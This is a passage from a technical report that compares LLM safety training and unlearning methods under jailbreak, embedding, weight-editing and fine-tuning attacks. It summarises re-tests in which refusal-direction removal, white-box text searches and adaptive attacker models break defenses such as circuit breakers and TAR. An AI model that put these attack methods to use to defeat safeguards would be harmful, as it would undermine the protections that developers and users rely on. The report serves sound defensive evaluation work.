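These margins are approximate. All three versions answered the same requests, so comparing their answers request by request would probably narrow the margins. But the margins don't include variation between training runs. The comparison uses one trained model per method, and a second training run could have produced different results.

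Abbas and colleagues suggest that LAT's direction works so well on the other versions because LAT gives the model a more precise representation of refusal, which an attacker can extract and use elsewhere. They had expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions, but found the opposite. When they measured how the activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in those differences in the LAT version, compared with about 54% in the standard version and 49% in the adversarially trained one.

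The adversarially trained version kept the most refusals in the first column, more likely because the attacker got a poor estimate of the refusal direction from it than because training had spread refusal over many directions. This version also had the least concentrated differences, which fits the idea that concentration makes a model easier to attack. But if its refusal had been spread over many directions, removing any single one should have had little effect, and removing LAT's direction greatly reduced its refusals.

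The experiment covers one small, old model and one type of attack, and Abbas and colleagues say the results may not carry over to larger or newer models. It also counts refusals, but an answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless to the attacker. Even the borrowed direction requires control over the model's activations, so nobody can use it through a chat window. An attacker with that control can try every available direction, so the lowest figure in each row is the most relevant.

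### Attacks made with and without a defense

A more complete experiment of this kind concerns a defense that developers add while the model runs, so it isn't a training method. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, then rebuilds the activations from that description. Some detail is lost on the way. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted one into each of six open models. They then ran a white-box search for text that makes the model comply, once against the original model and once against the defended version, and tried both sets of attacks on both versions. These are the attack success rates, so lower is safer:

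| Model | Attack made for the original: original / defended | Attack made for the defended version: original / defended |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 53.2% / 7.1% | 9.6% / 23.9% |
| Gemma 9B | 77.3% / 9.2% | 31.2% / 38.1% |
| Gemma 27B | 74.8% / 38.5% | 27.1% / 41.5% |
| Llama 8B | 49.5% / 22.5% | 26.1% / 14.2% |
| Llama 70B | 43.1% / 18.1% | 42.7% / 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% / 9.6% | 23.9% / 16.1% |

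On the three Gemma models, whether the original or the defended version ranks as safer depends on which version the attacks were made for. On Gemma 2B, the defense appears to cut the success rate from 53.2% to 7.1% under attacks made for the original, but to more than double it under attacks made for the defended version. The standard errors are two to three and a half points, so the reversals on Gemma 2B and 27B are well beyond what chance would explain, though the reversal on Gemma 9B is not. When each version faces the attack made for it, the defense roughly halves the success rate on all three models. On all six models, the defended version also has a lower maximum success rate across the two attacks, so it is the better choice against an attacker who can use either one.

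The two Llama models show the opposite pattern. The defended versions resisted the attack made for them better than the borrowed one, which again suggests that the direct search was failing. On the defended Llama 8B, plain harmful requests with no attack succeeded 26.1% of the time, more often than either attack. Saiyed and colleagues argue that the defense doesn't rely on masked gradients, because gradients still pass through the autoencoder, but available gradients can still fail to guide the search to a strong attack. The search had clearly missed much stronger attacks, because when they tripled its length on 50 requests, attacks made for the defended Llama 8B went from 24% to 64% success on the original.

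Attacks also transferred unevenly across the six models. Attacks made for undefended models had a median success rate of 7.5% on defended models, while attacks made for defended models had a median of 12.65% on undefended ones, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. An evaluator who borrows every attack from undefended models therefore gives this defense an advantage. The same could happen in a comparison of training methods if one trained model differs much more than the others from the model the attacks were made for.

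### R2D2 and the attack it trained against

An older example comes from R2D2, the adversarial training method that Xhonneux and colleagues later improved on. *HarmBench* (2024) introduced it alongside a comparison of 18 attack methods on 33 models and defenses. R2D2 trains the model on text attacks from one gradient-based search. A single such attack took about 20 minutes to find, so the method keeps a pool of 180 and improves a few of them against the current model at each step. If *x* is an attack, *t* the harmful opening it aims for, *r* a fixed refusal and *p* the probability that the model assigns, the training lowers

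$$-\log\big(1-p(t\mid x)\big) \;-\; \log p(r\mid x).$$

The first term penalizes the harmful opening, and the second rewards the refusal. A third term, left out here, preserves ordinary conversation.

*HarmBench* reports these attack success rates for R2D2 and two other models. Zephyr 7B has the same base model as R2D2 but no safety training of its own. Llama 2 7B Chat has a different base model, and Meta trained it on attacks written by people.

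| Attack | R2D2 | Zephyr 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The white-box search that R2D2 trains against | 5.5% | 69.5% | 32.5% |
| A language model that rewords the request after each reply | 48.0% | 58.8% | 9.3% |
| A similar attacker that explores several rewordings at once | 60.8% | 66.5% | 9.3% |

R2D2 is far safer than Llama 2 7B Chat against the search it trained on, but far less safe against the two attackers that reword requests. Because the two models were built on different base models, it is hard to say how much of this reversal comes from the training method. Comparing R2D2 with Zephyr isolates the method better. R2D2 was safer than Zephyr against every attack, but its lead shrank from 64 points to 11 and then 6 as the attack became less like the one used in training.

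The attackers that reword requests need only the model's replies, yet they did much better against R2D2 than an attacker who could see the weights. A white-box attacker could also reword requests, so R2D2's worst-case attack success rate was at least about 60%. The 5.5% was low because one search failed. The average success rate also hides this weakness, since R2D2's was the third-lowest among the open models, behind two versions of Llama 2. *HarmBench* suggests that adversarial training may need several different attacks, and some later methods, such as MixAT, combine more than one kind.

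### Attackers who see output scores

Gray-box comparisons of safety training methods are hard to find, partly because papers disagree about which attacks count as gray-box. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), a large benchmark of attacks and defenses, lists the AutoDAN attack as gray-box. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls AutoDAN white-box and uses a different attack as its gray-box example, because that attack relies on output scores. Xu and colleagues put that second attack under black-box access in one table but describe it as white-box in their text. Grouping results by label would therefore mix attackers with different knowledge.

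One attack in *HarmBench* is guided by the probability the target model gives to a harmful answer, which an attacker can read from output scores. It succeeded on 43.5% of requests against R2D2, 62.0% against Zephyr and 4.3% against Llama 2 7B Chat. The three models rank in the same order under attacks that reword requests, but the white-box search succeeded less often against R2D2 than against Llama. This is one attack on models from 2023 and early 2024, so it is weak evidence of how today's methods would rank.

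Saiyed and colleagues also ran a search that uses output scores without gradients, although they count it as white-box. With this attack, the ranking of the original and defended Gemma models no longer depended on which model the attack was made for, and the defended versions were safer either way. But the attack was weak. On four of the six original models it succeeded less often than the plain request, so the stable ranking isn't much evidence of how the models would rank against a capable gray-box attacker.

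Park and colleagues compared black-box, gray-box and white-box attacks on seven released models. They also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, which most comparisons hold fixed. They made each attack against a model in its default state, then reused it unchanged after giving the model a new system prompt that set a personality and didn't concern safety. Plain harmful requests failed under all of the new prompts.

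On Llama 2 7B, the gray-box attack succeeded on 2% of requests in the default state and on 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious personality. The same change raised the black-box attack's success rate by 4 percentage points and did not raise the white-box attack's. Other changes made models safer. For example, one prompt lowered the white-box attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 54% to 2%. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one new prompt raised the success rate.

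An attack can work much better on a slightly different setup of the same model than on the one it was made for. Park and colleagues link this to a refusal-related direction in the activations, much like the one that Abbas and colleagues removed. System prompts moved the model's activations along this direction, and their position along it predicted whether attacks succeeded. The effect is large enough to change a ranking based on a single system prompt, but it is an open question whether some training methods make a model more sensitive to it than others.

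### What a fixed set of attacks can rank

Most public comparisons choose a set of attacks once and use it on every model. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) tested how much the resulting ranking depends on which attacks are chosen. They ranked 34 released models by how well each resists attacks when it runs an agent, a program that uses tools such as email or web search on somebody's behalf. The attacks came from a game in which 947 people tried to break ten such agents, with each person attacking one of seven models. From 194,331 different attacks, they kept 210 and ran them on all 34 models.

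Bazinska and colleagues then recomputed the ranking, leaving out each attack's results on the model that players had made it for. The order didn't change. This is only limited evidence that borrowed attacks and attacks made for each model give the same ranking, because they had chosen the attacks with the highest average success across the seven models. Attacks that exploited a weakness of only one model had little chance of being included.

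Other changes did affect the order. Bazinska and colleagues compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. They wrote ten new scenarios, with similar routes of attack but different goals, and had a language model adapt the attacks to them. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the original. The language model then adapted those attacks back to the original scenarios, and the correlation was 0.57.

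Neither test varied what the attacker knew. The first changed both the scenarios and the attacks, while the second changed only the attacks, which two rounds of automatic rewriting had weakened. The lower correlation in the second test suggests that attack quality matters more than the scenarios, as Bazinska and colleagues also conclude.

The evidence is thinner than 34 models would suggest, though. They report that about 97% of random rankings would have a correlation below 0.75, and about 90% a correlation below 0.57. With 34 models, the second figure would be above 99.9%. Both percentages fit a comparison of seven models, for which the formula is

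$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{56},$$

where *d* is the number of places that each model moves. A correlation of 0.57 then corresponds to a sum of 24, as when three pairs of models two places apart trade positions. One random ranking in ten would match the original at least that well, so the test can't show much about how stable the order is.

Large grids of attacks and defenses have a different limitation. They contain few training methods, and the two described here contain too few to rank. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, started from 19 attacks and 15 defenses and used the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. They left out training methods because many companies that deploy a model can't retrain it. Xu and colleagues tested 13 attacks against five defenses, of which only circuit breakers is a training method.

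The grid by Xu and colleagues includes circuit breakers and other kinds of defense, such as a filter that screens requests. They measured the share of previously successful attacks that each defense stopped, and the ranking changed with both the attack and the model. On a Mistral model, circuit breakers stopped 63% of successes by an attack that spreads over several turns of conversation, and the filter stopped 21%. Against an attack that disguises requests as programming tasks, the filter stopped 96% and circuit breakers stopped 80%. On a Llama model, the filter stopped 52% of the conversational attack's successes and circuit breakers stopped 24%. A defense can stop a larger share of one attack's successes than another's and still leave that attack with a higher success rate, if it worked more often without the defense. On the Llama model, circuit breakers stopped about 87% of one attack's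 successes and 90% of another's, but the first attack still succeeded on about 3% of requests and the second on about 10%.

Borrowed attacks can also make the ranking of models in a grid arbitrary. Luo and Han reused texts from white-box searches on other models, with the same number of attempts on every model. One set succeeded on 2 of 100 requests against Llama 2 and on all 100 against Llama 3. Another succeeded on 97 against Llama 2 and 30 against Llama 3. This may be because each set suited the model its makers had used for the search.

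A grid can still rank public attacks by how well they work on given models with a given number of attempts. It can help a company choose between filters if the company's likely attackers reuse public attacks. It can also expose a weak defense, but a low attack success rate is little evidence that a defense is strong.

Luo and Han chose the five attacks for their main tests by how well they worked on undefended models, and acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at a particular defense. They argue that picking attacks to suit each defense could look like cherry-picking, and that running every attack against every defense would take too many resources. Making new attacks for each defense and trying them on all the others would take far more. Testing 19 attacks against 15 defenses involves 285 combinations, and also varying which defense each attack was made for would raise that to 4,275.

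## Experiments with prompts and with changes to the model's weights

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can attack it by writing prompts or by changing its weights. Several research groups have run both kinds of attack on the same models. The safety training methods that best resist prompts are often not the ones that best resist weight changes, and most methods fail about equally when the tampering is strong enough.

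### Eight unlearning methods under both kinds of attack

Che and colleagues used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024. RMU, RMU with LAT, RR and TAR work as described earlier. GradDiff trains the model to predict hazardous text badly and harmless text well. RepNoise pushes the activations on hazardous text toward random noise. ELM trains the model to answer like someone who never learned the subject. PB&J alters the activations in ways that hurt performance on hazardous text but barely affect performance on other text.

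For each method, the researchers saved eight checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different points in training. They added a public TAR model, for a total of 65 models, and then ran five input attacks and six tampering attacks. In each input attack, an automated search, another language model or a person finds a single piece of text to use for all the questions. Two of the tampering attacks disturb the embeddings or activations, one deletes some weights, and three train the model further, either on harmless text or on biology papers.

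The table shows the percentage of hazardous biology questions that each method's best checkpoint answered correctly, with the method's rank in parentheses. Lower scores are safer, and guessing gives 25%. The "best" checkpoint is the one that combined the most unlearning with the least loss of general ability.

| Method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 24% (1) | 38% (7) | 71% (8) |
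| GradDiff | 25% (2) | 27% (1) | 67% (7) |
| RMU | 26% (3=) | 34% (6) | 57% (2) |
| RR | 26% (3=) | 28% (2) | 66% (6) |
| TAR | 28% (5) | 29% (3) | 36% (1) |
| RepNoise | 29% (6) | 30% (4) | 65% (5) |
| PB&J | 31% (7) | 32% (5) | 64% (3=) |
| RMU with LAT | 32% (8) | 39% (8) | 64% (3=) |
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |

ELM ranks first without an attack, seventh against input attacks and last against tampering. RR ranks second against input attacks and sixth against tampering, and RMU is the reverse. Spearman's rank correlation between the two attack rankings is about −0.16, so a method's rank against one kind of attack barely predicts its rank against the other. GradDiff and TAR severely damaged the model's fluency, scoring 0.13 and 0.12 on a conversation test where the original model scored 0.78. Without these two methods, the correlation is about −0.23.

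Eight methods are too few to estimate the first correlation precisely. Its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.8 to +0.6, so close agreement between the columns is unlikely, but most other relationships remain possible.

Many of the gaps are also small. The test has a little over a thousand questions, so the difference between two methods has a margin of error of roughly four points from chance. ELM ranks first by only one point. Five methods are within five points of each other under input attacks, and five are within three points under tampering. The clearest reversal is between RR and RMU, where RR leads by six points under input attacks and trails by nine under tampering. Even this result comes from one training run per method, and another run could have given different gaps.

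Once the attacker can tamper with the model, every method except RMU and TAR ends up within seven points of the original model's accuracy. Fine-tuning attacks took little compute, needing at most a few dozen training steps, whereas some of the automated text searches ran the model thousands of times. Against six of the eight methods, a single training step raised accuracy by more than 25 points.

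Che and colleagues' combined score for unlearning and general ability ranks RR first with 0.96 and ELM second with 0.95. On this evidence, a company that hosts a model and doesn't offer fine-tuning could reasonably choose RR. If the model's weights are released, however, attackers can change them, and RR and ELM rank sixth and last in resistance to such attacks.

### Why tampering can predict prompt attacks but change the order

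Che and colleagues also report that tampering attacks predict how well input attacks will do. This seems to conflict with a correlation near zero, partly because they make two separate claims about prediction.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks raised accuracy at least as much as the best input attack. The same was true on 60 of the 65 for a further input attack, which the UK AI Security Institute kept secret from most of the team. But an estimate of the danger can be high enough for every model and still put the models in the wrong order. RR scores 66% under tampering and 28% under input attacks, while RMU scores 57% and 34%, so RR has the higher score under tampering and RMU has the higher score under input attacks.

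Che and colleagues also report that, across the 65 checkpoints, models that regained more knowledge under some tampering attacks tended to regain more under input attacks. These tampering attacks were disturbing embeddings and activations, deleting weights, and fine-tuning on harmless text. But the highest figures in the tampering column generally come from fine-tuning on biology papers, which gave a different pattern of results. Three main patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in the results, and the largest separated fine-tuning on biology papers from all the other attacks.

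Unlike the eight checkpoints in the table, the 65 also vary in how far unlearning had progressed. No attack can restore much in an early checkpoint, because it has unlearned little, while in a late one there is more for any attack to restore. That alone would produce some correlation, even if the methods had no consistent order. Che and colleagues gave less weight to checkpoints that had unlearned little, which reduces this effect but probably doesn't remove it.

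Tampering results are still useful to someone who cares only about prompts. Adding them to input attacks raised the correlation for predictions of the worst input attack from 0.77 to 0.83, so Che and colleagues recommend tampering tests as a safety margin even for hosted models. Tampering results didn't improve predictions of the average input attack. In a parallel test on nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again did more damage than the best input attack on eight. Nine models were too few to show a clear correlation.

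### The same attack, run again

Researchers designed two of the methods in the table, RepNoise and TAR, specifically to withstand fine-tuning. The original RepNoise paper reported that the protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. Tamirisa and colleagues described TAR as the first method that was robust under their demanding tests.

By the end of 2024, new tests had cast doubt on both claims. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeated the original fine-tuning attack on the published RepNoise model five times, using the original code and data and changing only the order of the training examples. The originally reported results fell within the range of the new ones, but in two of the three main configurations, the most harmful of the five resulting models was almost as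 harmful as an unprotected model after the same attack. Repeated runs of the original attacks on TAR also overcame its protection, as did small changes to the training software or to the format of the test questions.

An attacker can fine-tune a model several times and keep the best result, so a single run represents only one attempt. If results vary more from run to run for one method than for another, a comparison based on single runs can favor a method by chance. Repeating the runs takes little time when each lasts minutes, but much more when it has to be done for every attack and every model.

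Qi and colleagues considered only the attackers that the original papers had described, and acknowledged that the defenses may still make attacks harder for some attackers. They objected mainly that the papers' claims were too broad. They compared those claims with the rating of a burglar-resistant safe, which can cover only resistance to an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

### Stronger tampering leaves no order

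*TamperBench*, a benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, searches for good attacks much more systematically. It covers 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama 3 8B protected by published methods such as RR, LAT and TAR. Its nine attacks either fine-tune the model on harmful or harmless data or disturb its embeddings. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials of each fine-tuning attack on each model and report the most harmful one within the 10% utility limit, measured on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The embedding attack took so much compute that they ran it in only one configuration.

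Every model's worst score exceeded 0.74 on a harm scale from 0 to 1. Unprotected models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. A version protected with CRL, a method related to circuit breakers, reached 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the same model without protection. In a smaller test on models with 32 and 70 billion weights, fine-tuning did about as much damage as it did to the 8-billion-weight versions, or more.

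TAR did better than the others, with a worst score about 0.12 below that of the unprotected model. However, TAR training had lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Some of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but a more lenient grader raised the score only to 24%.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses to three models themselves. Four, including CRL, changed the average harm under malicious attacks by at most 0.04 on two of the models. Because many of the defenses were meant for weaker attackers, the researchers also ran a weaker attack, with less training and mostly harmless data. They tuned two of the defenses against this attack, then searched again for the best attack on each tuned model.

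Under the weakened attack, a tuned version of Booster, which trains the model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning achieves less, cut the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. It cut the score on the base version of Llama 3 8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. A version of TAR cut the score on the chat version of Llama 3 8B from 0.39 to 0.22. Under the strong attack, all of these defended models scored 0.82 or more, whether or not the defense was tuned.

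This is a ranking collapse. The weakened attack revealed large differences between defenses, but the strong one pushed all the scores into a narrow band near the top of the scale, where unprotected models also scored. The ranking didn't reverse, because no method that trailed under the weakened attack led clearly under the strong one. TAR's lead over the other public models comes closest to an exception, but a developer would have to accept a badly damaged model to get it.

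Booster's result under the weakened attack can still matter to a company that fine-tunes models for its customers. The company can limit the amount of training and screen out most harmful data, so its attackers may resemble the weakened one. Nobody can impose such limits on a person who has downloaded the weights.

### How a utility limit affects the ranking

Evaluators can set the utility limit at different levels. Let $h(c)$ be the harm score after attack configuration $c$, $u(c)$ the model's utility afterwards and $u_0$ its utility before the attack. With a permitted loss of $\tau$, the reported score is

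$$H_\tau = \max\{\,h(c) : u(c) \ge (1-\tau)\,u_0\,\}.$$

A larger $\tau$ admits more configurations, so the reported harm can only stay the same or rise. The increase differs between models, which can change their ranking. When Hossain and colleagues raised $\tau$ from 10% to 20%, harm increased most noticeably for two of the smaller Qwen models. With no limit, the most harmful version of one attack on Qwen3-8B cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

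A strict limit therefore favors models that break when someone tampers with them. This is reasonable if the feared misuse, such as help with weapons research, needs a capable model. It's less reasonable for abuse that a weak model could also produce, such as threatening messages, where a looser limit would better match what an attacker needs.

The choice of $u_0$ also matters. Hossain and colleagues measure it after applying the defense, so utility lost to the defense itself doesn't count. An attacker on TAR therefore has to preserve a score of only about 16% on MMLU-Pro. If the threshold were instead a tenth below the original model's score, it would be about 40%, and the TAR model would fall short of it even before an attack.

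A damaged model can also get a low harm score because its harmful answers are vague. Vagueness doesn't explain all of TAR's advantage, because the TAR model still refused 38% of requests after malicious attacks, compared with 10% for the unprotected model. Low ability also doesn't guarantee a low harm score. Two other defenses cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, but the models' average harm under malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

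The same filter changes which methods rank first in Che and colleagues' comparison. GradDiff ranks first against input attacks and TAR ranks first against tampering, but models trained with either method barely produce fluent text. If the evaluator excludes both for that reason, RR ranks first against input attacks and RMU ranks first against tampering.

Measurement error makes strict limits less exact than they look. Hossain and colleagues used 560 MMLU-Pro questions, so a score of 45% has a margin of error of about four points either way. A model with that score may lose up to 4.5 points, so chance can decide whether a borderline configuration counts.

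### Changing the weights without training

An attacker can also edit the weights directly. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested an edit that weakens the model's refusals without further training. They compared TAR with SEAM, a method that makes harmful fine-tuning wreck the model.

SEAM works on gradients. If $g_h$ is the gradient of the loss on harmful text and $g_b$ the gradient on harmless text, a small training step of size $\eta$ on harmful text changes the harmless loss by about

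$$-\eta\, g_h \cdot g_b.$$

SEAM's training pushes the two gradients to point in opposite directions, which makes $g_h \cdot g_b$ negative and the change positive. Each step that teaches the model harmful answers then makes it worse at everything else. A utility limit favors this kind of defense, but an attacker who doesn't fine-tune the model won't trigger it.

Kuo and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B on three public sets of harmful requests. In the lower rows of the table, the attacker tries several versions of the edit, and a request counts as a success if any version makes the model comply. The figures are attack success rates, first for SEAM and then for TAR.

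| Attacker | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2% / 5% | 0% / 4% | 1% / 29% |
| Controls how the answer begins | 6% / 9% | 7% / 13% | 10% / 27% |
| Edits the weights, 1 random version | 4% / 5% | 4% / 13% | 5% / 30% |
| 5 random versions | 16% / 12% | 16% / 35% | 22% / 52% |
| 20 random versions | 39% / 19% | 49% / 52% | 56% / 66% |
| All 96 versions | 73% / 26% | 96% / 68% | 93% / 77% |

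On every set of requests, SEAM looks safer in the first three rows and TAR looks safer in the last. This reversal depends on the attacker's budget as well as on what the attacker can change. With a single random edit, SEAM still looks safer. On BeaverTails, TAR looks safer by the fifth version, but on the other two sets this takes more than 20 versions. Elsewhere in the paper, Kuo and colleagues give lower figures for TAR under the full search (62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench), which would widen TAR's lead.

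The few edits that work well on SEAM work on nearly every request, so an attacker can find them quickly by first testing the edits on other requests. With ten versions chosen this way, the attacker's success rate on AdvBench was 96% against SEAM and 52% against TAR. Without any safeguard, the full search succeeded on 85% to 97% of requests, so SEAM gave little protection against this attacker. TAR gave more protection, but Kuo and colleagues found that safeguards generally made the model worse at following ordinary instructions.

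*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports similar failures in three other open models, one of which has a self-destructing safeguard. Attacks through prompts or activations, which need no training, substantially raised the rate of harmful answers. Testing only with fine-tuning can therefore miss the attacks on an open-weight model that take the least compute.

### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

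Most of the methods so far try to hide or remove knowledge that the model already has. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed documents on hazardous biology from the data before training began. This involves no further training, so it isn't a safety training method in the sense used here, but it is a useful comparison because it leaves an attacker much less to recover.

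They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The stricter of two filters removed 8% to 9% of the documents, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. They compared the filtered models with an unfiltered model to which they had applied circuit breakers, either alone or combined with LAT. Which approach did better depended on the attack, and sometimes on the form of the questions:

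| Test of hazardous biology knowledge | Better protection |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, no attack | Circuit breakers, slightly |
| Same topics, choices not shown together | Filtering, slightly |
| Prompt with sample questions and answers | Circuit breakers |
| Automated search for text | Filtering, on average |
| Disturbed activations, multiple-choice questions | Circuit breakers with LAT |
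| Disturbed activations, choices not shown together | Filtering |
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | Filtering |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous biology text | Filtering |
| Passage containing the answer in the prompt | Circuit breakers |
| Fine-tuning and the passage together | Neither |

The methods differ most under fine-tuning. Filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, while earlier methods had failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid the circuit breakers but had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. Circuit breakers can stop a model from using information that the attacker supplies, which filtering can't do, but only until the attacker removes them by fine-tuning. Combining the two gave the best overall results, though the attack in the last row still defeated it.

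These results show one way that prompts and tampering can produce opposite rankings. Circuit breakers interfere with how the model uses hazardous information, wherever that information comes from, but a little training can undo the interference. A model trained on filtered data can still use such information when given it, but an attacker with the weights has little to restore. The evidence covers one subject and models that were weak for their size, so the gap could differ in larger models.

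The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that it cost about $200. The post's author knew of no rigorous study of how such costs grow with model size, so nobody can yet say how much filtering would protect a leading open-weight model.

O'Brien and colleagues also found a flaw in the multiple-choice test that Che and colleagues used. A model can get 46% of the biology questions right by always picking the longest answer. An attack that restores only a model's skill at guessing could therefore look like one that restores knowledge. Most of the tampering results in the earlier table are well above 46%, but the small differences under input attacks could partly reflect guessing. O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the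 choices alone, and added a version of the test that scores each answer separately.

### A case where the order mostly held

The ranking doesn't always change. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) studied eleven methods for stopping the image generator Stable Diffusion from producing unsafe pictures. They fine-tuned the protected models on harmless pictures, as an ordinary customer might, without trying to break the protection, and then measured how well it survived.

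For a representative group of methods, making each fine-tuning step change the model more weakened the protection but did not change the order of the methods. The overall ranking also counts initial safety, image quality and how well pictures match their prompts. Across nine changes to the scoring formula, this ranking's correlation with the original never fell below 0.96, and the top three methods remained the top three.

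The order was less stable when the kind of fine-tuning changed. Alam and colleagues' robustness scores give a rank correlation of about 0.86 between training all the weights and training only the layers that connect text to images, and about 0.61 between training all the weights and training a small add-on. The method RECE ranked first or second in all three cases, while UCE went from second to third to seventh.

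Adding hostile prompts had a similar effect. Alam and colleagues tested the fully fine-tuned models with prompts written to get around safety measures. The resulting ranking had a correlation of about 0.63 with the ranking on their standard set of harmful prompts, and UCE again fell from second to seventh. The individual scores are hard to interpret because, under the published formula, a model whose safety didn't change should score 0.5, yet some score close to 1.

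Wide gaps between the methods' scores probably helped preserve their ranking. Under full fine-tuning, robustness scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.98, so moderate changes could shift every score without changing the order much. The training strengths tested were also too low to make all the methods fail, whereas *TamperBench* reached that point with its strong attack on language models.

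## Re-tests of published methods by machines and people

Almost every safety training method fails under strong tampering. Attackers who can only write prompts have come close to the same result. Researchers took longer to show this because a good prompt is harder to find than a good fine-tuning run. Much of the evidence comes from re-tests, in which a new team attacks a model after its developers have published their own results.

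### Successive tests of circuit breakers

Several teams have re-tested circuit breakers, the method that disrupts the activations behind harmful answers. In the original paper, Zou and colleagues tested two open models with plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. Averaged over the ten tests, the attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on a Mistral model (a cut of 87%) and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B (a cut of 90%). R2D2, the adversarially trained model, averaged 31.7%. It beat the circuit-broken Mistral model in only two of the ten tests, and one of those used the white-box search that R2D2 was trained against.

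Zou and colleagues chose their training settings by how well the model resisted a fixed list of attacks. They also tested an attack that requires access to the weights because it changes the prompt's embeddings instead of its words. It succeeded on 15.7% of requests to the circuit-broken version of Mistral and 9.6% of requests to that of Llama 3.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found these two figures suspiciously low. In other fields, an attacker who can shift a model's inputs without limit should always succeed, so a low success rate suggested that the search was failing. They made two changes to the search that took no extra computing power, and success rose to 57.2% and 51.7%. When they then collected 20 answers during each attack and counted a request as broken if any of them was harmful, success reached 100% on both models. They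 checked 20 answers by hand and found one that the judge had wrongly called harmful, but other answers had also broken that request.

The same attack also succeeded 100% of the time on three models without circuit breakers, so its success rate can't rank models with the defense above those without it. The three models weren't the ones Zou and colleagues had started from, but this hardly matters, because no model can do worse than 100%. Comparing the attacker's effort would have been more informative. If the original Llama 3 broke after two answers and the circuit-broken version after fifteen, for example, the defense would still slow the attacker down. Schwinn and Geisler add that this kind of access is unrealistic for a hosted model, so the result matters mainly for open-weight models.

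Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, returned to attacks that change only the text. The standard white-box search looks for wording that makes the model begin its answer with a fixed opening that agrees to the request. A model can produce that opening and continue with nothing harmful, or give a harmful answer that begins differently. Geisler and colleagues instead guided the search with a judge's scores of the model's actual answers. The table compares results on Llama 3 8B with and without circuit breakers.

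| Attack | Original model | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard text search, run by Zou and colleagues | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Standard text search, run by Geisler and colleagues | 35% | 2% |
| Text search guided by the model's own answers | 73% | 23% |
| Changed embeddings, run by Zou and colleagues | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Changed embeddings, run by Schwinn and Geisler | Not tested | 100% |

The better text search did not change the order, and the circuit-broken model's lead grew from 33 to 50 percentage points. But the original model failed only about three times as often as the circuit-broken model under the new search, down from about 17 times as often under the standard one. Developers can use the percentage-point difference to see how many harmful requests the defense stops, and the circuit-broken model's 23% failure rate under the new search to see how many still get through.

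Geisler and colleagues also report a 50% success rate against circuit breakers, but this figure is not comparable with the others. They started the search from the original model's harmful answers, so they used only requests on which an attack had already broken that model. The original model's failure rate on these requests is 100% by construction, so the circuit-broken model still does better. The judge that guided the search also scored the results, so its mistakes could have inflated both of their new figures, although Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic problem in a random sample of answers.

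Part of the gain in these re-tests came from judging more than one answer. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, calculated that the standard text search uses less than 0.01% of its computing power to generate the single answer that testers judge. They shifted some of this computing power from improving the prompt to generating more answers, and tested four open models, including Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers. Attack success rates rose by up to 37 percentage points with the same total computing power. They also report that the models' safety ranking can change when testers count several answers instead of one.

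In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% attack success rate against circuit breakers using only prompts. Their attacker was a language model without safety training. It proposed a prompt, received the response and a score, and tried again, while the researchers kept training it on its best-scoring attempts. It had 32 sessions of five attempts for each request. The attacker had a description of the defense and a score based partly on the defended model's output probabilities, but didn't use the model's weights, which makes it an adaptive gray-box attacker in this report's terms. Unrealistic attacker access therefore can't fully explain the failure of circuit breakers.

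### Twelve defenses, each with its own attack

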